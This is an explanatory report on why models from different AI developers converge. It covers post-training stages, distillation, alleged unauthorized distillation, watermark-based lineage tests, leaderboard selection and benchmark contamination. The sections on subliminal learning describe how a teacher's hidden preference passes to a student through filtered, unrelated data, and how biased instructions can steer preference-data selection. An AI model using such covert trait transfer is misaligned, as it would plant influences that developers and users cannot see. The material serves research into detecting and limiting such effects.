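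The older view is that post-training narrows models' outputs. Parikh credits Kirk and colleagues, in a 2023 paper, with showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models generalize better but give less varied answers. In this method, the reward comes from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, write that earlier studies have most consistently identified post-training as the main cause of narrower outputs. They therefore use base models as the baseline for measuring how eight open model families narrow the range of climate solutions they mention.

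Narrowing each model's answers makes two models more alike when they already favor the same answers, but it can make them less alike when their favorites differ. Suppose one base model, asked for a metaphor about time, answers "river" 50% of the time and "thief" 30%, while another does the reverse, and they rarely give the same answer otherwise. Their answers match about 30% of the time. If post-training raises each model's favorite to 90% and leaves the other answer at 5%, they match only 9% of the time. Whether post-training makes models from different providers alike therefore depends on whether their base models share favorite answers and whether post-training changes those favorites.

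### Similarity after each stage

Fortier and colleagues gave the 100 open-ended requests from the Hivemind study to two open model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute's post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and both families went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. After each stage, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each request and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of answers from the same model.

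For the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the average was 0.79 after SFT, 0.82 after DPO and 0.83 after reinforcement learning. For the eight-billion-parameter Tülu model, it was 0.71, 0.80 and 0.81. The larger versions of both followed similar paths. The requests with the most uniform answers after SFT mostly still had the most uniform answers after the later stages, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the convergence is already strong after SFT, before any preference training.

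This conclusion fits Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt have similarity scores of about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. If that baseline applies to these models and this embedding program, Olmo 3 7B was already well above it after SFT, and the later stages added only 0.04. The smaller Tülu model was no higher than the baseline after SFT, and DPO added nearly all of its later excess over the baseline. The comparison omits the base models, which need special prompts to answer requests, so it cannot show how much similarity SFT added.

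### Planting metaphors in the training examples

To test whether SFT can create a favorite answer, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples from LIMA, a small public instruction set, and 30 metaphor examples. None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons the researchers expected for those topics. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. Learning the format was enough to bring out a clear favorite for every topic except hope, such as a river for time and a shadow for doubt.

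In separate training runs, the researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the examples. When they added the comparison the model already made most often, it rose to between 48% and 92% of outputs, depending on the topic. When they added the sixth most common comparison, it reached only 1% to 12%. In the last version, they added implausible comparisons of each topic to food, with time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake. The model did not adopt any of these, although the test prompts had the same wording as the training instructions.

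The model began to use the sandwich metaphor once the researchers had added five to seven copies of it to the training data. SFT can therefore introduce a new favorite metaphor, but it needs more examples to do so than to strengthen an old one. Five copies among fewer than 1,000 examples are about 0.5% of the data. The same share of Olmo 3's two million or so SFT examples would be roughly 11,000. The experiment does not show whether a large training set would need that many copies or only a handful.

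The implausible examples also made the model's favorite answers less common. In a second version of the experiment, which updated all of the model's weights instead of training a small add-on, the cupcake example cut the model's use of photographs as a metaphor for nostalgia from 79% to 32%, even though no answer mentioned a cupcake. In the original version, the favorite's share fell less on average, from 39% to 32%. Unusual examples may loosen a preference without replacing it, which would give developers some room to make answers more varied through their choice of SFT data.

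### Prompting base models directly

If the preferences come from pretraining, base models should show them too. Fortier and colleagues tried three prompts on three base models. The simplest asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "Here is a metaphor about time", and the answers varied widely. Another put three well-known metaphors before the unfinished sentence. The third opened with a cheerful chatbot-style line ("Sure! Happy to help.") and produced the most uniform answers. The table gives the most common comparison under that prompt and its share of each model's 100 answers.

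| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The three models come from different developers, but they share a favorite on two of five topics. For hope, their favorites differ but are all sources of light. For time, Llama and Olmo have strong and opposite preferences, so their answers would match in at most about 24% of cases.

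Post-training seems to have replaced Olmo's preferred metaphor with the one Llama already preferred. The sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from Olmo 3 after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all compare time to a river, though there is only one sample per model and stage, and the request was worded differently. The researchers suggest that a base model holds several common associations and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data determines which one appears. When they replaced the well-known metaphors in their prompt with less conventional ones, the river's share fell from 82% to 27%.

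Chatbots can also influence base models. Qwen3 needed less guidance than the others to converge, and the researchers think this may be because its pretraining data contained more assistant-like text. Olmo 3's pretraining also used other models' reasoning traces and a filter trained partly on ChatGPT conversations. Some preferences that seem learned from human writing may therefore have come from chatbots.

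### How close each stage comes to other models' answers

The metaphor experiments mainly measure how uniform one model's answers are. Parikh asked checkpoints from open models the 96 one-word questions and scored their answers against those of the 105 finished models, which comes closer to measuring similarity between providers. The table gives the average surprisal in bits (lower means more conventional answers) and, in brackets, the share of answers that match the group's most common one.

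| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

SFT brought the models much closer together than any later stage did. In the largest model, it accounted for 92% of the total change. Part of this change is only the base model learning to answer the question, because a raw completion can wander into unrelated text.

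To separate the two effects, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model gave to about six leading answers per category. The base models already ranked the group's most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with about 17% by chance. SFT did not raise that percentage, but in the largest model it raised the common answer's share of the leading answers' total probability from 0.44 to 0.58. For one-word questions, SFT mostly strengthened preferences that the base models already had. The test may overstate the agreement because it cannot detect when a base model favors an answer outside those six.

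The word "serendipity" is an exception. When Parikh asked the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B to pick any word, it never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After SFT it was the most common choice, at 14%, and its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but in some of them a simulated tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". The evidence is correlational, and the smaller Olmo and Tülu models never chose the word in 50 attempts, but it suggests that a detail of the fine-tuning data can give a model an answer that the base model did not favor.

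### The case for preference optimization

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the main loss of variety in answers to DPO. The evidence comes from Zephyr, which its developers made from Mistral 7B by SFT and then DPO. Liu sampled ten short answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and grouped answers that had enough letter pairs in common. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

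These percentages correspond to zero, three and eight questions, so they are weak evidence that one stage is responsible. The average number of groups per question fell about equally at both stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. Stronger evidence for Liu's view is that the model's uncertainty about each next token fell more than twice as much at DPO as at SFT. But in the Tülu 3 family the later stages slightly increased the number of groups, and only one question ended with a single group. Liu concludes that the effect depends on the training recipe.

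The Tülu result seems to contradict Fortier and colleagues, who found that DPO made the smaller Tülu model's answers much more similar. But the two studies used different questions, and Liu's method measures shared wording rather than shared meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows that variety of wording and variety of meaning can even move in opposite directions. Between the base and final versions of one Olmo 3 model, variety of wording in its stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the paper's scale, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

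They also offer an explanation for why studies disagree about the stage at which variety is lost. They compared versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. The reasoning version, whose SFT answers came from only two models, QwQ and R1, lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning at SFT and another 4 points at DPO. The instruction-following version, whose SFT data came from more sources, including three GPT models, lost 38% at SFT and another 23 points at DPO. In the end, the reasoning version kept 34% of the base model's variety and the instruction-following version kept 38%.

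The comparison is complicated because the instruction-following version started from the reasoning version after SFT and regained some variety when it trained on the broader data. Still, most of the loss occurs before DPO starts if the SFT data is narrow, while broad data leaves more variety for DPO to remove. A version trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining kept 93% of the base model's variety, but it was much less accurate. Some of the loss is welcome, because a model's answers vary less when it stops making mistakes. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one coding test, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

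| Study | What it compares | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fortier and colleagues | Meaning of one model's answers to open-ended requests | Already high after SFT, with a further rise at DPO in Tülu 3 |
| Parikh | One model's one-word answers with those of 105 others | Mostly at SFT |
| Liu | Wording of one model's short factual answers | At SFT and DPO in Zephyr, hardly at all in Tülu 3 |
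| Karouzos and colleagues | Meaning of one model's answers on 15 tasks | At SFT or at both stages, depending on the SFT data |

Only Parikh compares a model's answers with those of other developers' models, so that study is the most relevant to provider diversity. The other studies show when a model's range of answers narrows, but not whether another provider's model narrows to the same answers.

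### What laboratories share at this stage

Public datasets are the best-documented link between different developers' post-training. Zephyr's DPO stage used 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection that any other developer can use. Public data can also contain test material. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data for 13-token sequences that also occur in their 15 test sets. Nine sets had little or no overlap, but six had between 7% and 30%, which the researchers trace to common sources. Models trained on such collections may therefore get the same practice on test-like questions.

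Open developers also publish their recipes in detail. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 use the same three stages, and Zephyr and Tülu 3 use the same value for a DPO setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Their results still differed. Tülu 3 gave the common one-word answer 18% of the time and Olmo 3 7B gave it 42%, and Liu found less narrowing in Tülu 3 than in Zephyr. The choice of training examples and the base model probably matter more than the order of the stages.

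Far less is known about closed developers. Outsiders cannot tell which public instruction sets, if any, went into GPT, Claude or Gemini, and Parikh notes that applying the checkpoint results to leading commercial models is only an analogy. The least documented link is the commercial suppliers that sell written answers and human ratings to AI developers. A supplier that serves several laboratories could use the same writing guidelines, raters or even examples for all of them. This is a plausible cause of similarity, but the data and contracts are private, the checkpoint studies do not test it, and there is no public measurement of it. Developers can also share post-training data indirectly, by using the same model to write the answers.

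### Can post-training make different base models alike?

Post-training appears mainly to bring out preferences that base models already share. Base models from different developers tend to favor the same one-word answers and some of the same metaphors, and SFT makes them give those answers much more consistently. This added consistency alone can greatly increase agreement between providers' models.

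Post-training can also change the preferences themselves. "Serendipity", the river and the repeated sandwich metaphor are small examples, and the DeepSeek models are a larger one. V3.2 descends from the same base as the March 2025 version of V3, with further training but no new pretraining run. Parikh found that their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. Later training made the two models less alike. If it can move a model away from the common answers, it can presumably also move one towards them.

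A direct test of what post-training adds would train two base models from different developers on the same post-training data, then train copies of them on data that differs between the two, and compare how often their answers match in each case. The closest existing study, by Chang and colleagues, examined jailbreak failures but had no second group of models with different safety training.

The same test should count shared wrong answers, because none of the four checkpoint studies measures how often two developers' models make the same mistake at each stage. Karouzos and colleagues give one reason to expect post-training to affect these shared mistakes. When they took the most common of 16 answers to each TruthfulQA question, every model did worse than when it answered once with its most probable words. They attribute this to the models settling confidently on the misconception that the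 question is meant to test. Such a model will usually repeat the mistake if asked again, and asking another provider's model will help only if that model has settled on a different answer.

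## Distillation: what a model inherits from another developer's model

The examples used in post-training can give a model preferences that its base model lacked, and developers often take those examples from another developer's model. Two providers' models could then give similar answers because one learned from the other or both learned from a third.

### Four routes from one model to another

**Open distillation.** A developer may train on another model's outputs with permission, as the Olmo team did with QwQ and R1. Companies also distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In the simplest version, the teacher's answers serve as ordinary SFT examples. A developer that can run the teacher itself can also use the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. The student then minimizes

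loss = average over positions of Σ p_T(v) × log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ]

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the teacher, asked for a tree, gives oak 90%, maple 8% and birch 2%. A sampled answer usually shows the student only "oak", whereas the probabilities show it all three preferences at once.

**Unauthorized collection.** A company can also send prompts to a rival's model through its public interface and save the answers, which may breach the rival's terms of service. It usually trains its own model on the text alone, because closed models rarely reveal full probabilities. It can also use the rival's model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek did this with Claude. The grades could then serve as the reward for reinforcement learning,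 and a student trained this way would learn to produce answers Claude rates highly rather than to imitate Claude's writing.

**Synthetic datasets.** Laboratories and data vendors publish or sell collections of model-written answers, and other developers use them for SFT or preference optimization, sometimes without knowing which model wrote them. A model can even influence a dataset that it did not write. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, studied a method that starts with existing preference pairs and scores each one by how much a biased instruction, such as "You love owls", shifts a model towards the preferred answer:

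score = log [ P(better | instruction) / P(worse | instruction) ] − log [ P(better) / P(worse) ]

If the instruction raises the ratio of the two probabilities from 2 to 6, the score is ln 3, or 1.1. Researchers keep only the highest-scoring pairs, and a student trained on them with DPO can pick up the bias. A developer that filters data with another company's model could therefore pass some of that model's preferences on to its own model.

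People post chatbot answers online, web crawls collect them, and the student model learns from them in ordinary pretraining. These answers come from many chatbots and are mixed with far more human writing, so they would probably make the student resemble chatbots in general rather than one in particular.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can inherit a trait that its training data never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. After this training, the student named owls as its favorite animal more often.

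The effect depends heavily on the student's starting weights. The instruction or training that made the teacher favor owls also slightly shifts its choice of numbers. A student that starts with the same weights as the teacher and learns to reproduce those numbers tends to change in the same way, so its answers about animals change too. A student with different starting weights can learn the same numbers through adjustments unrelated to owls. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

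Later experiments mostly agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between an Olmo model and a Qwen model. The student did not name the animal clearly more often than before in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, and trained students on the answers. A student that started from the same model gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting, and 32.5 points in a second setup. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on answers from a teacher without the skill.

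In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions to the limit. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which let them vary the starting weights, the order of the training text and the corpus separately. For each pairing, they counted how many students favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the typical gain among only those students, so it overstates the average effect.

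| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
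| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between separately trained models therefore occurred but was much weaker. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Tang and colleagues often got their strongest Pythia results across models after long training that damaged the student's general ability, which a commercial developer would not accept.

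When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, the gap between same-model and cross-model students disappeared. A preference for bears passed between models of different sizes and families in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include a value for "bear" at every position, so the trait was not really hidden. Leaving animal names out of the calculation removed almost all of the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. This method is also mostly limited to open models and a developer's own models, because a rival that buys answers from a closed model does not see all of its probabilities.

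Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is even within one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it arises from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. They also found it sensitive to context. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without a system prompt. Feng and colleagues also found that a liking for cats barely passed to the student when they updated every weight on 25,800 examples. The student named a cat in 3% of answers, compared with 87% for the smallest add-on. But they report that full training transfers the trait with far more data, and Tang and colleagues saw it in a small Pythia model too.

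For customers, a model's starting weights matter more than this dispute. GPT, Claude and Gemini presumably began from different random weights, so a hidden quirk in one is unlikely to pass to another through training data that shows no sign of it. Products that different companies build on the same open model are more exposed because they share starting weights.

### What ordinary answers carry

Real distillation uses answers to ordinary questions, which carry much more information about the teacher than numbers do. In a 2026 experiment, Draganov and colleagues gave ordinary instructions to a teacher that favored a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted answers that mentioned the subject, using rules and a language model that was told what to look for. Students trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases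 Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that the preference passed between model families such as Gemma and GPT.

The filters probably missed subtle hints. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the remaining answers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* found that simple text embeddings could reveal the topic even when it wasn't specified in advance. Opinions can therefore pass between developers' models, but they do so through the meaning of the text, so a developer could in principle find and remove them.

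Style and stock answers should pass to the student at least as easily, since every answer displays them. Olmo 3's loss of variety after SFT on two teachers' answers fits this, as do Fortier and colleagues' planted metaphors, but neither result measures whether a student became more like its particular teacher. The student can also learn skills that the teacher's answers demonstrate, which is the usual purpose of distillation.

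It is much less clear whether students inherit particular errors. When a question has a known answer, as in mathematics, a developer can discard the teacher's mistakes before training. It can't do this for questions of taste or factual questions without an answer key, so the teacher's misconceptions may survive distillation more often than its arithmetic mistakes. None of these experiments measured how often a student gave the same wrong answers as its teacher on new questions, the figure that matters most for provider diversity.

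### What companies say about unauthorized distillation

Most public evidence on unauthorized distillation comes from the companies that say rivals copied their models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) cites a January 2025 Axios report of OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output. Anthropic has since published more detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers a further accusation in June, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* covers Anthropic's September claims.

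| Accused | Exchanges or responses, according to Anthropic | Date of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | 28 million | June 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 23 million, from May to July | September 2026 |

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on September 30 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot. It said they had been trying since July to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

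The accused companies have said little. None of the three developers named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who once led a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

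The companies making the accusations also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and its February post uses the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which the company already supported. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched the profiles of particular staff, and that industry partners confirmed some of the findings. These claims are specific, but outsiders cannot check them, and IBTimes UK reports that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the campaigns. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, made similar accusations in an advisory on September 8, and that China rejected them as unfounded. The agencies may have seen private evidence,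 but their government is a party to the dispute over AI and chips.

Even accurate account records would show only what a company collected, not what it trained on or how much that changed its model. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing use in training. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released its model, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The alleged volumes are large enough to matter. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model used about 2.3 million SFT examples. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be more than five times that number, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would be about a fifteenth of it, although a model can influence training more through grading than through examples.

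One of the September accusations is more serious for customers than distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own users' requests to Claude and presented the replies as its own. It says this happened to nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, some customers who used Kimi to check Claude's answers were getting both answers from Claude. Researchers who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might have measured Claude's answers without knowing it.

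### Testing a model's lineage from outside

A chatbot's claim to be a rival's product is weak evidence of distillation. Web pages contain many conversations in which a chatbot names itself, so a model can learn the name from pretraining alone. A model that gives its correct name may still have been distilled from another, since a developer can delete such statements from the data before training, as the Olmo team did.

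Owners can gather better evidence by marking their models' answers in advance. In the scheme that Xu and colleagues tested, a secret key and the last two tokens of a text determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green" for the next token. The owner's model slightly favors green tokens, and a student that trains on its answers learns some of this preference. The owner later gives the student n pieces of text and measures g, the share of next tokens that are green. For an unconnected model, g should be near 0.5, and the chance of a value at least as high as the one observed is at most

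p = exp[ −2n × (g − 0.5)² ]

If 53% of the tokens are green, p is 0.17 for 1,000 texts and about 0.000000015 for 10,000. A slight preference for green tokens can therefore be strong evidence if the owner can query the student often enough.

The mark also lowers the quality of the teacher's answers. Xu and colleagues reduced this loss by favoring the green tokens that a stand-in student would learn from most. At the same accuracy on school mathematics problems, their method gave a p-value of 0.01 instead of 0.09. It also worked on a Llama student when the stand-in was a Qwen model. But owners would probably mark only suspicious traffic to protect quality for other customers, and detection weakens as the marked share of the student's data falls. A positive result also doesn't show whether the student's developer collected the answers directly from the teacher, because the student could have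 learned the mark from a purchased dataset.

Other tests need no mark. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing*, ask a model to pick an item at random, such as a letter from A to Z. They search for strings of words that make it pick a particular letter, favoring strings that don't work on an unrelated model. If 100 such strings were tried on a second, unconnected model, about four would work by chance. The probability of fifteen working would be less than one in 100,000. The test reliably recognized fine-tuned copies, although the p-value for one small Qwen model was 0.02, close to the usual limit of 0.05. However, the test is designed to detect models descended from the same weights, so a negative result is poor evidence that a student model that started from different weights did not train on the first model's answers.

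Shared rare answers are a more natural sign of distillation, but they are easy to misread. Parikh looked for pairs among 105 models that gave the same unusual answers more often than expected by chance. A simple test flagged 259 of the 5,460 pairs, but this was misleading because some models generally avoid common answers, and two such models will often give the same rare ones. A second test accounted for this and flagged 515 pairs, but it did not account for how far each model strays from the common answers. When Parikh accounted for both, the test flagged no pairs. However, this last test would miss many real connections because there were so few rare answers per pair.

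Pooling models by family gave a clearer result. Relatives shared specific rare answers more than these habits predict, and for 56 of 93 models the most similar other model was a relative, compared with about 43 expected. Guessing a model's family from its closest match would therefore have been wrong for the other 37, or about 40%.

At a threshold of 0.05, the p-value tests will flag up to one in 20 unconnected models by chance, so an owner who screens 100 such models could expect up to five false accusations. This assumes the null baseline is right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, warn that models trained on similar data can be mistaken for models trained on the same data. This is a particular problem for language models because so many corpora come from Common Crawl.

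### How much similarity distillation explains

Distillation can make one developer's model resemble another's, and the Olmo data show that developers distill other companies' models. Nobody has measured how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from distillation, and none of the outside tests has publicly confirmed an accusation of it.

The public accusations also leave much of the measured similarity unexplained. They mostly concern Chinese developers that allegedly copied American models. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 chose many of the same sentences in web documents, and OpenAI and Anthropic models used as judges made similar errors. None of these accusations is that either company distilled the other's models. Their models could still be similar because they trained on chatbot text from the web or datasets from the same suppliers, or for reasons unrelated to distillation,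 such as training on the same web pages or on human-written examples from the same vendors. The accusations don't explain why the Google and Writer models gave the same wrong answer nearly every time both were wrong, either.

Researchers could use open models to measure how distillation affects shared errors. They could train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with QwQ's answers and the other with R1's, then give both copies and both teachers new multiple-choice questions. Suppose the copy trained on QwQ's answers chose the same wrong option as QwQ on 50% of the questions that it and QwQ both missed, and the figure for the other copy and QwQ was 42%. Learning from QwQ rather than R1 would then account for 8 percentage points of the agreement. Repeating the experiment with several base models and several runs would show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

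## Common benchmarks, leaderboards and user preferences

Most developers report scores on the same benchmarks, compete for similar users and reward their models for similar answers. These shared targets could make initially different models alike, even when their developers train on different text and never see each other's outputs.

### How one reward acts on two different models

When developers train a model on rewards, they usually also penalize it for moving away from the model they started with. Training then looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximize

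average reward − β × Σ p(y) × ln [ p(y) / p₀(y) ]

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y, the sum runs over all answers, and β scales the penalty. The sum is 0 if training hasn't changed the probabilities, and it grows as they move away from their starting values.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so reward(y) − β × ln [ p(y) / p₀(y) ] must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

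p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp( reward(y) / β )

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Dividing each result by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution.

Suppose two models each answer a question with one of three trees. The first gives oak, maple and birch probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so their answers match 29% of the time. Both developers give oak a reward of 1 and the other trees 0, and both set β to 0.25. Training then multiplies oak's probability by exp(1 / 0.25), or about 54.6, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The first model now answers oak 98% of the time and the second 93%, so their answers match about 92% of the time, although the second model originally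 preferred birch.

The table shows how the result depends on β and on what the developers reward.

| Reward | β | First model says oak | Second model says oak | Answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 50% | 20% | 29% |
| 1 for oak | 1 | 73% | 40% | 37% |
| 1 for oak | 0.5 | 88% | 65% | 59% |
| 1 for oak | 0.25 | 98% | 93% | 92% |
| 1 for oak and 1 for maple | 0.25 | 62% | 39% | 46% |
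| First developer rewards oak, second rewards birch | 0.25 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Training models on the same reward makes them more alike only if one answer earns more than the others. For example, if models are asked to name a tree and "oak" and "maple" earn the same reward, each model keeps its original preference between them. If developers reward different trees, their models end up less alike than they were before this training.

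The penalty slows this process but does not reverse it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. With no penalty, both models would always say oak. Real training also stops before the optimum, and it cannot teach an answer that the starting model never gives, because zero multiplied by any reward is still zero. The formula therefore shows what a shared reward could do, but it does not measure how much of the observed similarity the reward causes.

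### Selecting models by the same voters

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into one score per model. Developers advertise these scores, so they have a reason to build models whose answers the site's voters prefer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed about two million Chatbot Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some providers could test several unreleased variants of a model on the site and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. A developer that releases the variant voters like best is optimizing for their preferences, even if it doesn't train on their votes.

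Some developers can also learn more from the site than others. A developer that serves its own model receives every prompt users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

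To measure how much such data help, the researchers fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter base model in three runs of equal length, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. They then compared each resulting model with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
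|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at giving the kind of answer that wins on the Arena but did not improve on a knowledge test, which is the expected result of training toward a style.

The site's operators, Arena, dispute much of the paper. They say that any provider may test unreleased variants, under a policy that has been public since March 2024, and that 50 tests raise a model's score by only about 11 points, a gain that fades as new votes arrive. They also object that the fine-tuning experiment does not show how the model would do on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a language model as judge instead of human votes. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, so both sides have a stake in the argument. Willison complained that the operators' reply did not address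 the incentive to test many variants and publish the best.

The dispute is about fairness, and its outcome matters less for how similar models become. Arena defends the site by saying that it helps providers find their best models, so both sides accept that developers use the same pool of voters to decide which model to release. Neither side measured whether the chosen variants resemble other providers' models more than the rejected variants do.

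### Coding benchmarks

AI companies also share a programming target, SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, and it became standard for companies to report a score on it when they launched a leading model.

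In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised others to stop too, partly because models had seen the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out details they could have learned only from training. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly from a short snippet of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task given only its ID number. All three had therefore trained on at least some of the same tasks and solutions.

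That finding shows that the models' training data overlapped, but not that any company deliberately trained on the benchmark. The tasks come from public code that many developers use for training, so a model could learn them without its developer intending it. Either way, leading models from three providers learned some of the same fixes, so they may agree on those tasks because they memorized the same text.

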